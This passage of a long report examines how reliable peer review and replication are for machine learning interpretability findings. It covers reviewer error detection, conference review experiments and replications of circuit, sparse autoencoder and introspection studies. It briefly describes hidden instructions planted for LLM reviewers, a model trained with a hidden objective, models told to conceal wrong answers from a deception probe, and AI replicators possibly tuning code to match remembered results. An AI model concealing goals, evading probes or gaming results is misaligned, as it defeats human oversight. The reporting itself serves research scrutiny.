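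The 2021 review form helps explain such misses. Under the form's definitions, a reviewer who chose "fairly confident", the middle of five options, had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details. Reviewers were also unpaid.

Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 NeurIPS review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with later citations. Among 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets, those with lower scores received fewer citations. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses acceptance only to screen out bad work, although citations measure influence, and a mistaken paper can be very influential.

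### Planted errors

To measure how well reviewers detect errors, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Between 418 and 522 of the reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review and predatory publishers.

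On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error they caught most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, which can make the groups differ from the start and so undermine the whole trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it. Among those who did not, fewer than 40% identified it in every paper.

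Journals normally use more than one reviewer, which helps. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of spotting any given error, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Together they would still miss about three errors in every nine. Real panels probably do worse, since some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and found only small differences in how well the groups detected errors. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later looked at ten studies of reviewer training and found that it may slightly improve error detection.

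*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* summarises an older experiment in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that a fictitious manuscript's results did not support its conclusions. This error is closer to the usual problem in interpretability, where a paper might measure a probe's accuracy and then conclude that the model uses the information.

Machine learning reviewers did worse than medical reviewers in a similar test. Slides on the NeurIPS website describe the design. The experimenters wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in the main text that affected a claimed key contribution. Between 2022 and 2024, they collected 79 reviews through the ordinary reviewing process of a leading AI conference, with the cooperation of its programme chairs. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that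 only one of the 79 reviews identified the error, and that the language model GPT-4 could identify some of the flaws.

One in 79 is a very low rate, but it may not generalise, a limitation the slides list as important. All the reviews concerned versions of a single paper, so they tested detection of only three errors, which may have been unusually hard to see. Still, the errors were in the paper's main claims, which reviewers are supposed to read. Even if the typical detection rate were ten times higher, it would be about 13%, less than half the rate at the *BMJ*.

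Planted errors are also a limited measure of peer review. They have to be in the text, where a careful reader could find them, but many serious problems with an interpretability finding are not. A reviewer cannot see the 15 omitted components whose labels looked wrong, or the earlier choice of layer that gave a poor result. And because every manuscript in the *BMJ* trial was faulty, the trial could not measure how often reviewers reject sound work.

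### Preprints and their published versions

If reviewers corrected many errors, papers should change between the preprint and the published version. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint sites for biology and medicine, with their published versions. All had been published in a journal by the end of April 2020. Software measured how much the wording of each abstract had changed, and four people then judged whether its meaning had changed too.

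A main conclusion had clearly changed in 17.2% of the abstracts about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes did not alter the overall message, and only one abstract had a main conclusion that contradicted the earlier version. More than half of the abstracts had smaller changes that softened, strengthened or slightly altered a conclusion. About 23% of the papers gained or lost significant content in their figures.

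This could equally mean that the work was already sound, as defenders of preprints can argue, or that reviewers missed flaws in unsound work, which the *BMJ* results make quite plausible. Some papers may have changed because their authors found their own mistakes. Brierley and colleagues could not easily tell why a paper had changed, because journals had published the reviewers' reports for only 12.4% of the non-COVID papers and 3.4% of the COVID papers.

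The sample also favours preprints that were published quickly, because only 3 to 4% had reached a journal by the cut-off date. The 184 pairs leave out any preprint that reviewers rejected for a fatal flaw, since it had no published version to compare. Such a rejection would be the clearest case of peer review catching an error.

*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* looked only at studies of COVID-19 treatments and other interventions, and found more change. The conclusion in the abstract changed in 33 of the 139 studies (24%) that had more than one version. But this count includes changes between two versions of the same preprint, before any journal had accepted it. In a third of the comparisons where results had changed, the number of patients had also changed, which suggests that the authors had collected more data.

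These studies are of limited practical use to the regulator. At least in biomedicine, someone who read the preprint of a paper that later passed review was probably not badly misled about the published paper's conclusions. The studies give no reason to trust a preprint that never went through review, and they cannot show that the conclusions were right in either version.

### Conference review under load

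Since those experiments, the main machine learning conferences have become far larger. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. It needed 17,886 reviewers in 2026, some of whom were authors who had to review so that their own papers would be considered. Many reviewers have used language models to help them.

ICML 2026 tried to control reviewers' use of language models with two policies. The strict policy banned it. The permissive policy let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish their own prose, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim and colleagues, working with the organisers, randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the strict one and compared them with 15,191 that stayed. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of those that stayed, and the average scores were almost identical.

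The rules changed reviewers' behaviour less than the organisers presumably hoped. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as written by a person, a machine or a mixture of the two. It classed only 52% of the reviews of strict-policy papers as human-written, against 37% for permissive-policy papers. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the strict-policy reviewers admitted to using a language model. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the files they sent to strict-policy reviewers, for any language model that read the paper to include two odd phrases in its output. This method caught 398 of the authors who were reviewing in return, and ICML rejected 497 of their submissions as a penalty.

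Detectors make mistakes, and their makers have a product to sell. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites Pangram's own estimate that about 21% of the official reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely machine-written, but notes that it has not been peer reviewed. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) points out that sorting reviews into "AI" and "human" is too simple, because many reviewers form their own judgement and then have a model tidy the wording. Kim and colleagues also cite a test of five detectors on more than 50,000 reviews, in which the detectors often mistook polished human reviews for machine-written ones. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the survey answers, which don't depend on a detector, support the same general conclusion.

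Machine help hardly affected the decisions in the ICML experiment, but that is weak evidence that it does no harm. The experiment compared policies that many reviewers ignored, and it did not test whether either group found errors. If most human reviewers miss a serious flaw anyway, replacing some of their work with a machine's could leave acceptance rates unchanged even if the reviews are poor. A machine might even catch more errors than human reviewers do, as the planted-error test with GPT-4 suggests. AAAI, another large AI conference, provided fully machine-written reviews alongside the human ones in 2026. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), participants rated them well on technical points but saw them as a complement to human review. In a survey cited in the same paper, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

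The largest randomised test of AI help for reviewers took place at ICLR 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system of five language models that read a review alongside the paper and sent the reviewer private comments. The system looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks. They randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it.

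Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that had received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews were about 80 words longer on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them clearer and more informative. The study, since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, is good evidence that the feedback made reviews more specific. The feedback probably also removed some mistaken criticisms by pointing reviewers to passages they had overlooked.

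But Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not to add new ones. It wouldn't alert a reviewer who had failed to notice that a probe lacked a proper control. Longer reviews are not necessarily better. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded with useless text.

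Reviewers also miss citations to work that doesn't exist. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, announced that it had found 100 such citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, according to the reference list of *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). An invented citation doesn't make an experiment wrong, but it is one of the easiest errors to check, since anyone can search for the title, and each of these got past several reviewers. Readers therefore can't safely assume that the same reviewers checked whether the authors chose a fair baseline.

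Whether a language model wrote a paper's reviews could matter in court. In *Gissantaner* and *Anderson*, judges accepted studies by a technique's own developers because independent scientists had reviewed the studies. If a language model wrote two of the three reviews, the other side's lawyer could reasonably ask whether any scientist had read the paper. For many machine learning papers, the lawyer could read the reviews, because conferences such as NeurIPS publish them for accepted papers. Most journals don't, so in this respect a conference paper gives a judge more information.

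### Three cases from interpretability

Nobody appears to have planted errors in interpretability manuscripts to test reviewers, so the only evidence from the field is individual cases. The case most favourable to peer review concerns a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model tends to give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". In a paper that ICLR accepted in 2023, researchers traced this behaviour to a small set of attention heads. This was one of the first attempts to explain a real language model's behaviour in this way.

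A critical reviewer noticed that the manuscript defined the task incorrectly. It described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but the experiments measured only whether the model gave "Mary" a higher score than "John". A model could pass that test while giving some third word a much higher score than either name. The authors corrected the definition.

The same reviewer also questioned the metric. The authors had averaged the gap between the two names' scores over many sentences, then compared the circuit's average with the whole model's. Suppose the whole model favours "Mary" by 3 points in each of two sentences, while the circuit favours her by 5 points in one and 1 in the other. Both averages are 3, so the circuit appears to match the model perfectly, even though it is off by 2 points in each sentence. Averaging the size of the errors instead would reveal the mismatch, and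 the published circuit does not score well on that measure. The programme chairs asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for changes to overstated claims.

A researcher who had helped the authors answer the reviews later wrote that the critical reviewer had impressed him, and that the episode was one reason he now thought better of academic peer review. His praise is more credible because he had been on the authors' side of the argument. He was not persuaded on every point, and still thinks the average gap is the right metric for this task. He also thinks the circuit is probably incomplete, but the reviewers can't be blamed for not asking for the test that suggests this, because it did not exist at the time and was partly inspired by the paper.

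A careful reader could have raised both of the reviewer's objections by comparing what the text claimed with what the experiments measured. Peer review is well suited to finding this kind of problem, but much less suited to finding out whether the circuit would turn up again if someone else wrote the code.

The second case reflects less well on peer review. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group is the set of ways to shuffle five cards. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle, which the network has to identify. According to the first paper, the network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices, while according to the second, it sorts the shuffles into families and determines which families the answer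 belongs to.

Both papers passed peer review. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe the two papers' conclusions as contradictory, and say that a third paper, by Wu and colleagues (2025), showed that both were partly right but not comparable because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues are arguing for a new system of auditing, so they have a reason to stress the conflict. The example is still troubling, because the networks were tiny and the mathematics of their task is completely understood. Reviewers could check that each account fitted the evidence presented for it, but they had no easy way to tell that a different account would fit as well.

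A regulator who relied on either paper in the months after it appeared would have been using a peer-reviewed explanation that was only partly right, and the paper gave no warning of this. A deception detector in a large commercial model would be much harder to check than a network that shuffles cards.

In the third case, the doubtful step was an inference that seemed natural. In 2022 NeurIPS accepted a paper by Meng and colleagues, usually known as ROME after the editing method it introduced. They gave a language model a prompt about a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, and scrambled the model's internal representation of the landmark's name so that it could no longer answer. They then restored the original activity one place at a time. Where this brought the right answer back, they inferred that the model was retrieving the fact. Restoring activity in the middle layers had the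 largest effect, and when the researchers changed the weights there, the model gave a new answer they had chosen.

In another paper that NeurIPS accepted, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested, fact by fact, the reasonable inference that successful edits confirmed the tracing method had found where the facts were stored. If the method locates a fact, editing should work best in the layer it identifies. They found almost no relationship between a layer's tracing result and how well editing worked there. Edits often succeeded in layers where, according to the tracing method, the fact was not stored. The editing technique still worked, and the tracing results could still be reproduced, but successful edits could no longer be used as evidence that tracing had located the facts.

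The later paper corrected the inference, and a diligent expert would find both papers in the peer-reviewed literature, but a less diligent one could cite only the 2022 paper and truthfully say that it was peer reviewed. When a court or regulator asks whether a paper was peer reviewed, it should therefore also ask about later peer-reviewed work on the same claim.

### What acceptance is worth

A simple calculation shows how such evidence affects the weight a regulator should give to acceptance. Suppose that 60% of submissions are sound, meaning that their main conclusions follow from their evidence, and that a conference accepts 35% of the sound submissions and 15% of the unsound ones. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for interpretability.

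If a conference receives 1,000 submissions, 600 of them sound, and accepts 210 of the sound papers and 60 of the unsound ones, its acceptance rate is 27%, about the same as ICML's in 2026. Acceptance raises the chance that a paper is sound from 60% to 78% (210 of 270), but more than a fifth of the accepted papers are still unsound.

The result depends on how well reviewers tell the two groups apart. The conference accepts 27% of submissions in every row of the table below, so an outsider could not distinguish the rows by acceptance rate alone.

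| Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Chance that an accepted paper is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.5% | 89% |
| 35% | 15% | 78% |
| 30% | 22.5% | 67% |
| 27% | 27% | 60% |

In the last row, reviewers choose papers entirely on grounds unrelated to soundness, so the regulator learns nothing about a paper's soundness from its acceptance. The planted-error test in machine learning suggests that actual reviewing may be close to this row for some kinds of error. The *BMJ* reviewers did better, since they found more errors when they recommended rejection. Even a very selective conference can be in the last row, since it may be selecting for novelty.

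Rejection is only weak evidence that a paper is unsound. With the original numbers, the conference rejects 390 sound papers and 340 unsound ones, so a rejected paper has a 53% chance of being sound, slightly below the 60% chance it had before review. A lawyer who learns that ICML once rejected the other side's key paper therefore has little new reason to doubt it, unless the reviews identify a specific flaw.

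The share of submissions that are sound also matters. If only 30% were sound, the same reviewers would accept 105 sound papers and 105 unsound ones, so an accepted paper would be as likely to be wrong as right. This is a concern for a young field in which researchers are still working out the proper controls.

The regulator might want to be more than 78% certain before relying on a deception detector. Reaching 95% would take evidence that a sound finding is more than five times as likely to produce as an unsound one. A test by an outside team, designed so that an unsound finding would usually fail it, might be strong enough, but another paper from the original team using the same code and model probably wouldn't be.

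## Replications of interpretability findings

Soon after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, trained sparse autoencoders to see whether the main result held. Anthropic's team had studied a one-layer language model, and many of the components they found each seemed to match one recognisable topic or pattern. Nanda used a different one-layer model and wrote new training code, which he released with the trained autoencoders and a tutorial so that others could examine the components.

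Nanda's informal check supported the main result. He looked at the first eight components that were active reasonably often and thought he could interpret six. But about 60% of his components were active on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and he could not interpret those. A similar cluster of rarely active components made up only about 7% of the Anthropic SAE that he compared with his own.

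The rare components were also strangely alike. Their encoder weights, which determine the activity a component responds to, pointed in almost the same direction in 97.5% of cases. A second SAE, started from different random numbers, learned the same direction, so it seemed to reflect something real in the language model. Yet when Nanda forced a new SAE to avoid that direction, another cluster formed around a different one, which he could not explain. The cluster's size may have depended on training details, since he restarted idle components in a simpler way than Anthropic did. He also got very few rare components when he later tried a two-layer model.

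None of this undermines Anthropic's main claim, because Nanda's SAE reconstructed the model's activity almost as well without the rare components. But the share of an SAE's components that are useful apparently varies a great deal with choices that a reviewer would hardly notice. Nanda was fairly independent, since he worked for a competitor, although he had co-written earlier papers with several of the Anthropic researchers.

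### Attribution graphs on small open models

In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model gets from one prompt to the next word. Researchers first train a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE and imitates the calculations in a model's layers using components that are mostly inactive. They then run a prompt, work out how strongly each active component influences later ones and the output, and remove the weak connections. The resulting graph is a hypothesis, which they test by altering some components. Anthropic used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internal activity outsiders cannot read.

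In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind described how several teams had rebuilt the method for open models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote a public library, Circuit Tracer, for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, separately wrote another library. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a third version for internal use.

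According to Lindsey and colleagues, the new versions reproduced many of the original findings. When Gemma 2 (2B) is given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", components for Texas become active first, followed by components that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. However, some components made no sense, and in many graphs the transcoder missed so much of the calculation that nobody could trace the important steps.

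The teams also came across a problem that more replications of the same kind would not reveal. Other researchers had presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show no helix, only what look like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures such as the helix, because training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its shape. Other teams that built transcoders would therefore probably find the lookup table too.

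The group was only partly independent, because two of its members, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, were the first authors of the two Anthropic papers that introduced the method. The EleutherAI and Goodfire versions are better evidence because those teams wrote their own code. The phrase "many of the findings" is also less precise than the regulator would want.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a stricter test, on a task whose mechanism was already partly known. The model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues showed in 2023 that certain neurons in GPT-2 small together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a transcoder with almost 590,000 components on the same model and built a graph for that one prompt. It then ran about 100 versions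 of the prompt, one for each possible starting year, to see what the most influential components did.

Some of the components behaved roughly as expected from the earlier study by Hanna and colleagues. One had an effect only when the war started between years 06 and 14, and it promoted end dates from about 10 to 30. But the component with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire concluded that the results validated the method's ability to discover interesting structure, but noted "intriguing differences" from the mechanism Hanna and colleagues had found.

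The replication succeeded if the claim is that the method picks out components relevant to the task, although Goodfire chose the clearest examples by hand. It is much less convincing as evidence that the method recovers the mechanism. Part of the difference may come from choosing components with a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had pooled many.

### Old circuits in new code

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reimplemented the experiments behind three published circuits. None of these researchers had worked on the original studies. One circuit was the "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small, which had been peer reviewed at ICLR. The other two had appeared on the Alignment Forum. One was for how a four-layer model fills in documentation for Python code, and the other was for how a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, recalls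 which sport an athlete plays.

Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still does the task. In the "John and Mary" case, the score is the circuit's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the whole model's preference. The original authors reported 87%. A score above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and a negative score means it prefers the wrong name.

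Researchers disable part of a network by replacing its normal activity with zeros, the average activity over many similar prompts, or the activity from one other prompt. They also choose whether to replace a component's whole output or only particular connections between components, and whether to do so at every word or only at some. Miller and colleagues varied several of these choices, and the score for the same circuit ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The original researchers had defined their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole components. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead, which fits the definition better, the median score was well over 100%.

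The circuit's score also depended on whether researchers averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the whole model gives the right name a lead of 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, while the circuit gives it a lead of 2 points on both. Averaging first gives the circuit 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The original authors averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores the other way. On some single prompts the score reached tens of thousands of per cent, which supports the ICLR reviewer's objection to averaging.

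The two Alignment Forum circuits were similarly sensitive. The peer-reviewed circuit was no more robust than these two, though this is a very small sample. Miller and colleagues thought that if the Python study had tested connections, its researchers might have trusted their circuit much less, or somewhat more. They did not think the result refuted the sports study, which was only meant to find where the model recalls the fact.

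Rewriting the experiments also explained an apparent failure of three automatic methods for finding circuits. An earlier study had tested them on tiny models, each built from a known program so that the correct circuit was known, and the methods seemed to miss parts of it. One of the missing connections carried only each token's position in the sequence. Positions are the same for every prompt of a given length, so swapping in activity from another such prompt preserves this information, while replacing the activity with zeros removes it. The correct circuits assumed zeros, but the methods used swaps. Once Miller and colleagues had made the two consistent and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

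### Why rewriting finds more than rerunning

Machine learning researchers often release their code, so rerunning an experiment and getting the same numbers is usually fairly easy. This catches missing files, undocumented settings and invented results, but it repeats any mistake in the code. Suppose a researcher accidentally trains a truth probe on some of the test statements and reports 95% accuracy. Anyone who reruns the code will also get 95%. Someone who writes new code from the paper's description will probably keep the training and test statements separate, get perhaps 70%, and start looking for the reason.

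Rewriting the code also forces people to make every decision again. Someone who writes a new script instead of running the finished one has to decide whether it replaces components or connections, and may then notice that the paper defines the circuit one way and tests it another. The faults that Miller and colleagues reported were all in the design of the tests, and they reported no coding errors. So their paper is good evidence that rewriting exposes questionable design. Rewriting very plausibly exposes more bugs too, but the evidence for that is mainly the experience of people who have tried it.

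Rewriting an experiment exactly takes time, because a researcher has to understand someone else's work in detail, and it usually earns little credit. Miller and colleagues had another reason to do it, because they were building AutoCircuit, a public library of faster tools for testing circuits. They thank Arthur Conmy, the lead author of the study of automatic methods, for helping them understand and reproduce it.

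When a replication fails, the original finding may be wrong, the replicator's new code may contain a mistake, or the replicator may have left out a detail that the authors never wrote down. People who fund or judge replications need to distinguish these explanations, which normally means asking the authors before announcing a failure. But if a result appears only when someone follows unpublished instructions, and the paper claimed that it was general, the claim was too broad.

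### The coffee component

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat the basic results of Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which found the Golden Gate Bridge component. Their replication comes closest to how a developer might use an SAE in a safety case. Two of them are philosophers in Munich, the third is at Caltech, and none is connected with Anthropic. They could not use Claude, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 components for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had written the component labels.

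The Anthropic result replicated in their first tests. They looked for a component as clear as the bridge component and chose one in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose steadily across four groups of sentences that ranged from irrelevant to directly about coffee. Steering, which means turning a component up or down to change what the model writes, also worked. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee after the researchers turned the component up.

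Ronge and colleagues began to find problems when they looked at other components. One in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When they turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another component, supposedly about Morocco, was active on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". A third, whose label mentioned climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

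The labels also described the differences between components poorly. Five components in layer 18 had labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each label, the researchers chose ten terms that should fit it best and measured how strongly all five components responded. The component with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

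Steering was unpredictable too. At the lowest strength tested, turning up a component for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. The model began to discuss tennis only at twice that strength. Steering generally worked best in the middle layers, had little effect in late ones and tended to make the model behave chaotically in early ones.

Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test a representative sample, so readers can't estimate from their paper what share of labels is wrong. Some of the faults may also come from the SAEs and labelling model they used. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million components, roughly a thousand times as many as each of theirs, and a better labelling model might have noticed the coffins. Anthropic itself wrote in its 2023 study that not all of its components were necessarily easy to interpret.

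Even so, the paper is a useful warning about the limits of replicating a demonstration. Anthropic showed that some components match a concept and can steer a model, and one good example is enough to replicate that finding. Such a replication would not help Dr Mora, the expert in the hypothetical loan case, if the customer's lawyer asked whether her component responds to deception or to the letters "decep".

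### Findings about closed models

Most outside attempts to check Anthropic's recent work need a substitute model, such as Llama. Anyone can pay to send prompts to Claude, but only Anthropic can read or alter its internal activity. Outsiders can therefore test whether a finding also holds in an open model, as Nanda did with Qwen in 2026, but they cannot test it in Claude.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotions such as fear and joy, and that these influence its behaviour. The representations were arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions, along a main axis with pleasant emotions towards one end and unpleasant ones towards the other. A representation's position on this axis had a correlation of 0.81 with the pleasantness of the emotion.

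Two months later, *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), which shares no authors with the Anthropic paper, repeated the analysis on two small open models. It found correlations of 0.76 in Apertus 8B and 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B. Reporting the highest value from any layer inflates these figures a little, but they are still close to the original. The pattern appeared in different layers in the two models. In Gemma, it was strong in the early layers and weakened sharply towards the end.

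*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a blog post, describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's emotion vector findings on Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic had not released its code, so the blogger wrote new code with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The post reports that nine of eleven checks succeeded, but it identifies only one failure, in which steering had the opposite of the expected effect. The reversal could be a real difference between Llama and Claude or a sign error, and it is hard to tell which without the original code.

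A failed replication on another model is even harder to interpret. In a study of introspection, Anthropic inserted the representation of a concept into Claude's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the thought, named it correctly and met all four of the study's criteria on about 20% of trials. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an independent researcher's attempt to replicate the result on one of the largest open models, in which none of the 400 trials met the criteria.

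Bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. The researcher ran 80 trials at each of five injection strengths. If Llama had succeeded as often as Claude at even one strength, there should have been about 16 successes. Weak injections had no visible effect, while strong ones made the model name the concept but write nonsense. However, the researcher had to compress Llama to fit it on rented hardware and could afford to test only two concepts, and either limitation could have affected the result.

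The Llama result is compatible with the Anthropic study if Llama lacks an ability that Claude has. The researcher leans towards this explanation and suspects that the ability comes from how Anthropic trains Claude. A sceptic can point to *Introspection or entropy*, which describes a control for experiments of this type. Its author injected one concept, such as oceans, and asked the model whether it noticed a thought about another, such as masquerades. Open models said "yes" about equally often whether or not the question named the injected concept, so their answers were poor evidence that they had read their own internal state. In a discussion of the Llama result, the researcher agreed that running this control on Claude would be decisive, and that only someone at Anthropic could do it.

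Researchers can sometimes get around this problem by building an open copy of a closed experiment. Anthropic had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to discover it, an exercise it called an auditing game. In December 2025, researchers released an open model with the same kind of hidden objective so that outsiders could try their own auditing methods on it. This works because the original model was an artificial test case, and a second one serves just as well. But to check a claim about the Claude model that customers use, an outsider needs access to that model, which a company can grant and a regulator might be able to demand.

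### The Second Look fellowship

Most of the replicators so far chose their own targets and worked in their own time or alongside other projects. In the summer of 2026, Second Look Research ran a full-time fellowship for replicating AI safety research. *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab* lists it as one of two summer programmes at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory.

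One of its replications repeats another experiment from Anthropic's introspection study. The researchers had asked Claude to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, or while not thinking about it. The word's representation was stronger when Claude was asked to think about it. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same effect in all 14 open models the fellows tested, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The fellows also used a stricter comparison than the original, checking the word's representation against those of unrelated words instead of against zero.

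The replication succeeded, but it made the finding look less remarkable. Even the smallest model showed the effect, and larger models had no clear advantage. The fellows therefore doubt that the effect involves anything like awareness of one's own thoughts. They suspect a simpler mechanism: the instruction marks the coming words as worth attention. They have not tested this directly, but the Anthropic study alone gave readers much less reason to consider it.

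The fellows then tested whether a model that can adjust its internal activity on request might be able to hide from a probe that detects deception, which is of more direct interest to the regulator. They told two Qwen models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects and conceal that they were doing so, and then added instructions to suppress any sign of deception. The models went on giving wrong answers, and the added instructions did not make the probe any worse at detecting them. This is mildly reassuring, although it covers one simple set-up and two models that had no training in evasion.

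Second Look's organisers often found that released code was incomplete or used different settings from the paper, and some papers had no public code. Writing up a replication could take longer than the programming. They now want to rerun the papers they have already replicated whenever a major new model comes out, and estimate that this would cost between nothing and $5,000 per paper, with a trusted undergraduate checking the results. They planned to begin in the autumn with one part-time student. These reruns would show whether a finding still holds, but because they reuse the same code, they would not catch mistakes that the first replication missed.

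### AI systems as replicators

If an AI system could do the programming, replication would take much less work. The blogger who tested emotion representations in Llama already used one. MechEvalAgent, a system from February 2026, goes further towards replacing the human checker: it runs the code behind interpretability research and checks whether the conclusions follow from the results. *Mechanist* (August 2026) includes a reproduction test on 16 papers.

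The main objection to such tests is that the AI system's training data may include papers or blog posts that report the original result. A system trained on the claim that a circuit recovers 87% of a model's performance might keep adjusting its code until it gets 87%, or stop looking for errors once it does. Human replicators have usually read the paper too and can make the same mistakes, but removing the result from an AI system's instructions may not help if the system learned it in training.

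Experimenters can prevent an AI system from reciting a result from memory by asking for a number that nobody has published. For example, if the system has to repeat the emotion analysis on a model released last week, it cannot have memorized the correlation. Experimenters can also plant errors in papers, as the *BMJ* did to test its reviewers, and count how many the system finds.

A model's memory of the original experiment can also spoil a replication of a behavioural study. Researchers have reported that newer models treat the scenario from a well-known experiment on faking good behaviour as suspicious, apparently because they learned about it in training. Rerunning the experiment on these models no longer measures the same thing. Researchers may have to keep a private version of the scenario for important experiments.

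### How often findings fail to replicate

Zephaniah Roe, a supervisor at Second Look, has claimed that the problem is widespread. He wrote on LessWrong that he and his colleagues were having trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers. One popular paper, he said, was mostly false and got its good-looking statistics from a very specific evaluation set-up. He thought that a junior researcher could check how solid a typical paper was in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year.

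Readers asked Roe to name the papers, but he declined. He said it would be unfair to name the popular one without a full explanation, which would take him about ten more hours. That is considerate to its authors, but it means nobody else can check his claim. One reader objected that without examples the post was indistinguishable from noise. Roe was also arguing for a replication team at the time, so he had a reason to think the need was great.

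He received some support in the discussion. A researcher who had worked on two prominent safety papers agreed that many papers in the field do not replicate well, and said that many follow-up experiments had failed to show the main effect of one of his own papers. Another team reported that checking a single paper had taken them far more than 25 hours, which supports the complaint but suggests the budget was too small. These comments were about AI safety papers in general and don't provide a figure for interpretability.

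Nobody appears to have measured how often interpretability findings replicate, and the cases here cannot be used to estimate a rate. Replicators tend to choose results that are famous, doubtful to them or easy to test, and someone whose attempt fails may never write it up. Counting replications would also be difficult, because results can be mixed within a single study. In Anthropic's introspection study, one effect appeared in all 14 open models the fellows tried, while another did not appear once in 400 trials on Llama. A useful estimate would need a random sample of findings, with the claims and the standard for success written down before anyone ran the experiments. In the discussion of Roe's post, one reader suggested that a replication team commit to a list of papers in advance, so that nobody could accuse it of picking the failures.

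## What a successful replication leaves untested

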